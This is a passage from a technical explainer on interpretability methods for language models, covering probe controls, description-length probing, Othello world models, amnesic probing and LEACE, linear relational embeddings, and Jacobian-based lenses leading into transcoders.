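Probes often do surprisingly well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word embeddings into a recurrent network that was otherwise untrained, and a linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. With the larger probe, the untrained network was slightly ahead, at 97.1% to 97.0%. The untrained network preserves each word's identity and mixes in some information about its neighbours, which is nearly enough for this task. The two networks differed more in selectivity, which with the linear probe was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

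The same baseline has since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well that model could use it to pick out the texts whose marked tokens matched the feature. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

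Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to just one token or a few, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "trumpet" is easy to describe accurately, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about trumpets. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

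Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed part of it at its random starting values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe had to rely on a few features. On a test that edits the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, reports that random features did markedly worse than trained ones when researchers used a few features to control how a model decides which of two people receives something. The usual scores are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's features reflect what a model learned, but a better choice of test can provide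 some evidence.

### The information was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole practice of preferring weak probes. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation R contains about a property T, the quantity of interest is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. A probe's average loss is never lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and on this view researchers should use the best one they can train, even if it memorises.

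They then prove that the answer is known in advance, because the activations of BERT, a 2018 model from Google, contain as much information about T as the sentence S itself: I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S). BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle one could recover S from them. This means that processing S loses no information about T, and it can't create any. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about T, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

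The proof is correct, but for stored facts it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Even in an untrained network, the activation at "Davis" identifies Miles Davis, and only one instrument is the right answer for him. In this sense the activation contains complete information about what he plays, even though the network hasn't learned that he is a trumpeter.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define what "easier" means. In their experiments, which used the strongest probes they could train, BERT had a modest advantage over fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. For part of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, by at most 12%.

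### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure of ease a month earlier. Imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, which they call the *online code*, the procedure is as follows:

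1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. With ten instruments, each label costs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one that it predicts with 90% confidence costs only 0.15 bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels.

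The total is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples, as it would if the activations were already organised by instrument, and long if the probe has to memorise each case.

On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers got 96.3% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags right but only 93.7% of the real ones, so accuracy ranked the two tasks the wrong way round. The code lengths were 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, and at the next layer the gap widened to 515 against 96. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings, and accuracy gave the wrong ranking for eight of them and code length for none.

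Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings. The code was about 50% longer for the random version, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

Code length is a good answer to the objection about mutual information, because a long code shows that the probe had to learn much of the task itself. But it measures how hard the information is for a trained probe to extract, which may differ from how hard it is for the language model's later layers to use.

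### The Othello board

The probe's design can also affect what researchers conclude about how a network encodes information. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network received only the names of the squares played, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

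Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified about 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified less than 2% in the best layer, but about 25% on a network with random weights. So the trained network itself represented the state of the board, apparently in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also used linear probes, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

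The labels mattered because a linear probe can't convert "mine or theirs" into "black or white". Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m · t = 1 and white when m · t = −1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum gives the right colour in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. The nonlinearity came from translating the network's terms (mine and theirs) into the researchers' terms (black and white).

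This correction overturned the claim about how the activations represent the board, but not the claim that one can recover the board from them. Both groups also altered activations to flip a disc, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This result supports a function claim as well as a readout claim. A storage claim about the board would make little sense, because the network works out the position afresh from the moves of each game. The procedure it uses to do this is stored in its weights, but the probes don't show where.

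### Removing what the probe found

Othello is a case where the network used what the probe had found. To test for this more generally, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the direction that a probe uses, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

h − (w · h) w

which has no component along w. Another probe may still find the property in some other direction, so they train a new one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP.

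Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's internal representation just before it predicts a word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so the unaltered model was right 94.0% of the time. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. But removing information about where phrases begin raised accuracy very slightly, to 94.2%. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, so the information was easy to read but BERT did not need it at this point. They suggest that an earlier stage may have used it. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property.

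It is hard to remove one kind of information without damaging others. To remove grammatical relations, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) took out 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12.3%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others. LEACE uses an exact formula to remove all linearly readable information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each kind of removal, with its accuracy after removing equally many random directions in brackets.

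| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the two alternative methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. These results still support the original conclusion about grammar, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that many papers since 2024 still cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

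Erasing information may be the wrong intervention. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They altered the activation to change or erase the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and used separate probes to check whether the alteration was complete and whether it had left the number of "keys" unchanged. No method did well on both checks at every layer, but switching singular to plural was far more reliable than erasing number.

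A related problem is that many properties have no natural "absent" value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data, because a patient can lack a symptom but a job applicant, for example, can't lack an occupation. Similarly, a musician always plays some instrument, so it would be better to change "trumpet" to "guitar" than to delete it.

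Even so, erasure remains a common tool. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether a model's self-reported willingness to take risks and its actual behavior have separate causes.

### Building a probe from a model of the activations

All the probes so far start with labels and search for any direction that separates them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, instead start with a hypothesis about how the activations are built and calculate from it what the probe should be.

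Their hypothesis is that an activation combines *fillers* with *roles*. In "the actor will see the chef", the fillers are "actor", "see" and "chef", and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a table of numbers, f ⊗ r, that represents the pair. The predicted activation is

h ≈ W · (f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

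where W is a matrix applied to the table after flattening it into one long vector. Zhang and McCoy fit the fillers, the roles, W and b to a model's activations at the full stop of each sentence.

A probe for the subject then follows by algebra. The probe subtracts b and approximately inverts W to recover the table. It then multiplies the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other two, which leaves only the subject's filler. Finally, it compares the result with the vector of every possible filler and selects the best match. All these steps are linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe.

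On models including Qwen3-8B and OLMo2-13B, these calculated probes were largely as accurate as trained ones. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of numbers, they also did badly at the same positions as the trained probes. These results are more informative than another high score would be, because the calculated subject and object probes must share a single vector for "chef", which is harder to satisfy by accident than when the two probes have nothing in common, as with trained ones.

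Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted equation to calculate how an activation should change when one subject replaces another. Patching in the calculated activation changed the models' answers almost exactly as patching in a real one did, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. This supports a function claim about how the models represent the subject of a sentence.

Calculated probes still require training. Researchers fit the equation to activations, using the labels as the equation's input instead of the probe's output. These experiments also don't concern stored knowledge, since every filler was a word in the sentence.

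### What a well-controlled probe supports

If the prompt doesn't mention the instrument, a linear probe that succeeds on new musicians but fails on a copy of the model with random weights is good evidence for a readout claim. Such a probe can't have got the answer from its labels or from hints in the names.

A claim that the model uses the information also needs an intervention along the probe's direction, which should affect the model's answer more than comparable random changes do. Finding no effect is weaker evidence against the claim, because the model may have used the information earlier, copied it to another position, or still have it in a form that a linear method can't remove.

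Even with controls, a probe is not evidence that particular weights hold the fact. At most, as with network B, it can show that the facts enter somewhere before the probe. In a large model, they could enter through the embeddings or any attention head or MLP up to that point. Finding the first layer where the probe succeeds doesn't narrow this down much, because an earlier layer may represent the instrument nonlinearly, as the Othello network did with black and white.

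## Linear approximations computed from the model's own derivatives

A probe learns from labels, so it can contain facts the model never learned. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by building their linear relational embeddings (LREs) from derivatives. Because the derivatives come from the model itself, they might also reveal something about its weights.

### From derivatives to a map

In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at "Davis" after some chosen layer, and let o be the last-layer activation at "the", which the output matrix turns into "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, the remaining layers compute o from s, so o = F(s) for some complicated function F. Hernandez and colleagues approximate F in four steps:

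1. Take an example subject s₀ and compute the Jacobian J of F there. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of o changes when entry j of s changes.
2. Near s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J · (s − s₀). Multiplied out, this is J · s plus the constant F(s₀) − J · s₀, which is an affine map.
3. Repeat this for eight subjects. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of the eight constants.
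4. Multiply W by a number β greater than 1, because the averaged Jacobian turns out to underestimate how much o changes from one subject to another.

The result is

LRE(s) = β · W · s + b

Each Jacobian is computed with the other seven examples and their answers in front of the prompt, which makes the model more likely to continue with an instrument. Averaging gives the right W and b if F is a straight line plus deviations whose values and slopes both average to zero over the subjects.

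The map can also run backwards. To change Davis's instrument to the guitar, take the late activation o′ from a run on Cat Stevens and solve for the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹ · (o′ − o)

The full inverse is useless in practice. One can think of W as a set of independent channels whose strengths are its singular values. The inverse divides by these strengths, so it amplifies a channel of strength 0.001 a thousandfold, and the weakest channels are mostly noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the strongest channels (198 of 4,096 for the instrument relation). They then add Δs to the real activation at "Davis" and see whether the answer changes. Inverting the map exactly would also mean dividing Δs by β, but the edits worked better without that division, so the prediction and editing tests use slightly different maps.

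### Forty-seven relations in GPT-J

Most of the experiments use GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. The dataset has 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 that reflect social biases, such as the gender people associate with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the examples that GPT-J answers correctly, compared the first token of each answer, and repeated everything 24 times with different sets of eight examples.

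Prediction agreement was over 60% for almost half of the relations. The table gives some of the results, along with the layer and the number of channels (the rank) chosen for each relation.

| Relation | Possible answers | Layer | Rank | Agreement (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 10 | 121 | 98 | 94 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 3 | 68 | 88 | 99 |
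| Athlete to sport | 5 | 6 | 117 | 76 | 94 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 9 | 198 | 59 | 76 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 6 | 126 | 21 | 49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 8 | 217 | 7 | 28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6 | 173 | 6 | 31 |

For chief executives, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6%, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. They infer that the model retrieves these names by a nonlinear procedure.

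The successes give some information about location. The same method did much worse when it started from the embedding of the subject's last token, so much of the information the map uses is added between the embedding and the chosen layer. It seems unlikely that W contains facts about new subjects from the MLPs after that layer. A neuron that responds only to Jimi Hendrix is off for the eight example musicians, so its derivative there is about zero and W would not include what it adds for Hendrix. If the map gives the right instrument for Hendrix, s probably already contains it. As with the probe on network B, this gives only the latest point at which the fact could have entered.

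The edits had nearly the same effect as replacing s with the target subject's real activation, which is the most one could expect. They succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the map's predictions. The gap was especially large for countries' currencies, at 98% compared with 58%. An edit only has to push the activation far enough in roughly the right direction, so a successful edit doesn't show that the map is accurate in general.

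Hernandez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between a relation's agreement and its edit success, after picking each relation's layer and rank to make the edits work best. When they picked the layer and rank for agreement instead, the correlation was 0.74. They had also chosen β to bring the two scores closer together, and with β = 1 the correlation was 0.58. The relationship seems real, but some of its strength comes from the tuning.

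The most practical use of the maps is the *attribute lens*, which applies a relation's LRE to an activation and decodes the result into words. Hernandez and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood. Some prompts contained a false sentence twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then the start of the same sentence. Others contained the false sentence once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the true answer was among the top one, two or three words, based on 11,891 prompts of each kind.

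| | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, GPT-J's output | 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54 | 65 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat, GPT-J's output | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63 | 73 | 78 |

The activation at "England" often still encodes "London" when the model is about to output "Oslo". This is good evidence that "London" can be read out from the activation. The prompt can't have supplied "London", but the result doesn't show which weights did.

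### Why the slope needs a multiplier

A one-dimensional example shows how averaging correct derivatives can produce a badly wrong map. Suppose s is a single number, −1 for a trumpeter and 1 for a guitarist, and F(s) = tanh(2s), an S-shaped curve. F is −0.96 for the trumpeter and 0.96 for the guitarist. The derivative, 2 · (1 − tanh²(2s)), is 0.14 at both points, so their average, W, is also 0.14, and b = 0 by symmetry. Without a multiplier, the map gives 0.14 for the guitarist, but the true value is 0.96. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.96, so β must be about 6.8 for the map to match it.

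Both subjects are on the flat ends of the curve, so the derivatives there don't reflect the steep part in the middle, where the slope reaches 2. The average derivative from −1 to 1 is 0.96. Hernandez and colleagues made the same comparison with real activations by following the derivative along the straight path from one subject to another. The true change was about 2.5 times the estimate from W for athletes' sports, and 4.3 times for the birthplaces that people's names suggest.

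The tanh curve only illustrates the problem. The paper points to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next component uses it. Making s longer has no effect after this rescaling, so W can give the right direction for a change in o but the wrong size.

The size matters because b is the same for every subject. If W · s is too small, b largely determines which word ranks first, and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. With β = 1, average agreement over the 47 relations was 43%. It rose to 59% with β = 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used for every relation in GPT-J. Even with β = 0, when the map ignores the subject, agreement was 17%. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that agreement can look too high when the model and the map both keep returning the same default token.

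### Is anything trained?

Hernandez and colleagues write that their method differs from probing by "avoiding the introduction of a training process entirely", because they extract the LRE from the language model. This is true of the entries of W, which nobody adjusts to fit labels, so the map can't memorise answers as the probe on network A did. But the researchers do choose the layer, the rank and β based on the results. These choices can inflate the scores somewhat, although three numbers are far too few to store a list of musicians and their instruments.

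"Extract" is more misleading. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 entries, so one W has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, and the maps for all 47 relations would have about 789 million, or 13% of the size of GPT-J. None of these matrices is stored anywhere in the model. For a single MLP with its residual connection, and leaving out normalisation, the Jacobian is

I + B · D · A

where A and B are the MLP's weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron for this particular input. W combines many such terms, along with the corresponding terms for attention, and then averages over eight prompts. The weights go into this calculation, but one can't recover them from the result. Networks A and B had the same Jacobian with the facts in different layers.

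Derivatives have an advantage over training because they provide more information per example. A regression from s to o has 4,097 unknowns for each entry of o, and eight examples give it only eight equations. The Jacobian at a single example describes how o responds to small changes in s in all 4,096 directions. This helps explain why the LRE beat a linear regression on the same eight examples. It is also why researchers have proposed matching Jacobians when they train transcoders.

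With enough data, though, the two methods can give the same result. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result of Stein's to show that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares regression slope if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For F(s) = tanh(2s), with s normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, both would be about 0.73. With only the two points −1 and 1, which are far from Gaussian, the average Jacobian was 0.14 and the regression slope was 0.96. So an averaged Jacobian is best seen as another way of estimating a linear fit, with its own errors.

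Some later work on relations trains the map instead of computing it from the model's derivatives. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) trains a parameterised function and still calls the result an LRE. A map trained this way needs the same controls as any other trained probe.

### Does linearity belong to the relation?

LREs work well for capitals and badly for fathers. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that this difference has more to do with the subject's activation than with whether the model handles the relation linearly.

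Their *entity lens* puts the subject into the prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't mention any relation. They compute Jacobians for eight other entities of the same type, such as eight other countries, and apply the average Jacobian to the subject's activation. Decoding the result gives a ranking of words the model might produce about the subject. In a contrastive version, they first subtract the other entities' activations, which leaves what distinguishes the subject from them. They then ask the model about a relation with an ordinary prompt and check where the lens ranked its answer.

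Rohweder and colleagues did this for 28 relations in the open model OLMo-3-7B, always at the same layer. Across these relations, the contrastive lens's typical ranking of a relation's answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the LRE's agreement for that relation. The lens had no access to the relation, its possible answers or any subject-answer pairs. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject. It rose to 0.78 when they controlled for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared each answer.

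They take this as a sign that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. A country's capital is prominent in the country's activation, but the name of a person's father rarely is in the person's.

The evidence is weaker for other models. In GPT-J, where Hernandez and colleagues did most of their work, the correlation was 0.43. Decoding the subject's activation directly, with no Jacobian, gave a better prediction than either version of the lens in GPT-J (0.47) and Qwen3 8B (0.79). In Qwen3 8B, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across eight wordings of the neutral prompt. The lens does badly for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation can't show what the LRE relies on.

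Their second experiment tests the LRE's parts more directly. The LRE adds a constant for the relation to a term that depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from another relation that has the same subjects, such as the constant for "capital" with the subject term for "largest city". They tested 24 athletes and 22 countries. Each country's capital differs from its largest city, so the answer shows which relation determined it. The table gives the number of correct answers.

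| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's term | Entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The map gave as many correct capitals with the matrix for "largest city" as with its own. So for these relations, most of what makes the map specific to "capital" is in b, while W mainly carries over information about the country. It would therefore be a mistake to take W for the relation. The matrices aren't fully interchangeable, however, since a subject term from a prompt about currencies got only six capitals right. The test is also small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the value of β after looking at an earlier version of it.

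The constant b may matter less for other kinds of relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that W without b does nearly as well as the full LRE for relations between forms of a word.

Rohweder and colleagues also show how agreement between an LRE and the model can mislead. The LREs for presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100%. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had put a space before each year as a separate token, so the LREs matched the model by predicting a space. With this corrected, agreement fell to 74% and 79%. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which an LRE can match without encoding where anyone studied.

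### Trained probes find linear structure that the derivatives missed

An LRE could fail because the activation doesn't contain the answer in linear form, or because the averaged Jacobian is a poor estimate of the best linear map. Ravfogel and colleagues provide evidence for the second possibility. Their theory predicts that each of a subject's facts is linearly readable, and they tested this in five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B.

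For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained an affine probe to map the activation at the subject's last token to the output-matrix row for the answer's first token. For "Miles Davis", that is the row the model uses to score "trumpet". This target is stricter than the late activation o, and they point out that Hernandez and colleagues, using Jacobians from a few examples, had reported no linear encoding of it. The probes used many more examples, and they were trained to match the row's direction but not its length, which avoids the problem that β is meant to fix.

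Each probe's score on new subjects was the average of 1/rank, so a correct answer ranked first counted as 1 and one ranked second as 0.5. At the best layer, the mean score across the five models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. On T-REx, a dataset compiled from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in three of the models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

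The Jacobian method's failure was therefore not good evidence that the information was missing or nonlinear. The same may be true of some relations that Hernandez and colleagues classed as nonlinear. But these trained probes can't show whether the model uses a linear procedure, because they find whatever a linear map can extract from the activation, however the model itself extracts it. An LRE instead approximates what the model's later layers do near the example subjects.

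The usual doubts about probes apply here too. For people, the score was already 0.44 on the input embeddings. For a name of several tokens, these embeddings contain little more than the last token, so hints in names may account for a good part of the score. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model's layers add facts about the person. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that their evidence for pretrained models is only correlational, unlike the evidence from their experiments with small transformers.

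In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) also replaced what they call "crude Jacobian approximations" with a trained probe. They tested the version of relational linearity that Marconato and colleagues proved identifiable from a model's predictions, and found that it varied between models, layers and phrasings of the relation. Phrasing had made little difference to the LREs of Hernandez and colleagues. For example, agreement for capitals stayed between 84% and 87% across four prompts.

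### Lenses that don't need a relation

Researchers also use derivatives to read activations without choosing a relation first. A *lens* turns an activation from any layer into a ranked list of words. The lenses here differ in what they do to the activation before they all apply the model's own final normalisation and output matrix.

The *logit lens* decodes an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer. This adds no parameters, but it assumes that all layers represent words in the same way. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the model and less so earlier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

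The *tuned lens* corrects for differences between layers with a separate affine map for each layer, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction.

The *Jacobian lens* makes a similar correction with derivatives. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers take the Jacobian from an activation at one position to the last-layer activations at that position and all later ones, then average it over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text. This gives one square matrix per layer, with no constant term. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before decoding it, so the top-ranked words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

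The choice of lens affects where a fact seems to appear. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To get to "eight legs", the model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top concept by layer 22, while with the logit lens, "spider" only appears after layer 26. Both lenses read the same activations, so it would be risky to treat the first layer at which a word becomes readable as the place where the model retrieved the fact.

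Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step, such as "spider". The Jacobian lens was the best at finding this step in every set, but in most layers it was the worst at predicting the model's next word. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next word, as expected from its training, but it tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. In the first third of the model, its matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from its constant, which is the same for every input. How well a lens predicted the model's next word was therefore a poor guide to whether it showed the model's intermediate steps.

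The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. On questions that take two steps, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and continents. They got the answer that matched the new country in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. These results support a function claim for some concepts, but the lens doesn't give full control over the answer.

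Failing to find content in a layer with the Jacobian lens is weak evidence that the content is absent. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens can't read it. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured the error of the averaged Jacobian in Qwen3-8B and found that it grew with a layer's distance from the end of the model, because more nonlinear computation lies in between. The results for capitals in GPT-J suggest that models store facts in early layers, where the lens is least reliable.

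### An exact linear map for one prompt

All these maps are inexact because they have to work for many inputs. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, drops that requirement and gets a nearly perfect match. The method treats some quantities as constants when computing the derivative. For example, the Swish function, which appears in many models' MLPs, multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x), between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we fix the gate at 0.88, the function becomes 0.88 · x, which is exactly right at x = 2. The ordinary derivative there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

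Golden does the same with the attention weights and the normalisation factors, and calls the resulting derivative the *detached Jacobian*. The model's last activation is then a sum with one matrix for each input token:

y = J₁ · x₁ + J₂ · x₂ + … + Jₖ · xₖ

For models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this linear approximation matches the real activation with a relative error of about one in a million.

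The exact match follows from the architecture, so the method should work just as well on a model with random weights. The match is therefore not evidence that the model has a simple linear structure. Golden's matrices hold only for the prompt they came from, just as a Swish function with its gate fixed at 0.88 gives 0.88 at x = 1 instead of the true 0.73. The contents of the matrices are more interesting. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", they have only a few strong channels, and some of these decode to the predicted word, "most", or to words about bridges.

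The table compares the methods by what they use from the model and what researchers add.

| Method | Taken from the model | Added by researchers | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | output matrix and final normalisation | nothing | any activation, but best in late layers |
| Tuned lens | the same | a trained affine map for each layer | any activation |
| Jacobian lens | the same, plus derivatives over 1,000 texts | the choice of texts and positions to average over | any activation, except in early layers |
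| LRE | derivatives and outputs for eight examples | the examples, layer, rank and β | one relation |
| Entity lens | derivatives for eight entities | a neutral prompt, the entities and the layer | one type of subject |
| Detached Jacobian | derivatives with some factors fixed | the choice of what to fix | one prompt |

The detached Jacobian is the closest of these to the actual weights. For an MLP it again has the form B · D · A, with the gates in D, and Golden can compute it separately for each layer, attention block or MLP. On a prompt about Miles Davis, it could show which neurons contributed to "trumpet". But a neuron that stores a fact about Davis and one that helps with any question about music would both appear as active entries in D. Telling them apart would require seeing what each does on other prompts, where these matrices no longer apply.

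## Replacement models tested on known mechanisms and on language models

Golden's matrices hold for a single prompt, but a transcoder's features stay the same on every prompt, so researchers can check what else each feature responds to. However, researchers have to train a transcoder, so it may, like a probe, contain things the model never learned.

### How researchers train a transcoder

A transcoder for one layer takes an MLP's input x and computes

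z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the vector that this feature adds to the output. Researchers record the MLP's real inputs and outputs on a large amount of text. They then adjust the transcoder's numbers to minimise

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where y is the MLP's real output. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate output. *DifFRACT* (2026), which fits transcoders to an image generator, divides the error by the variance of the MLP's outputs. This let one value of λ serve many layers, though the image and text parts of the generator still needed different values. Neither term in the loss depends on how the MLP gets from x to y.

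In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. If a¹, a² and so on are the feature activations at each layer, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) · a¹ + W^(2→ℓ) · a² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) · a^ℓ

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty for each feature i:

λ · tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i)

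Here c is a constant, a_i is the feature's activation, and ‖W_i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty approximates a count of active features.

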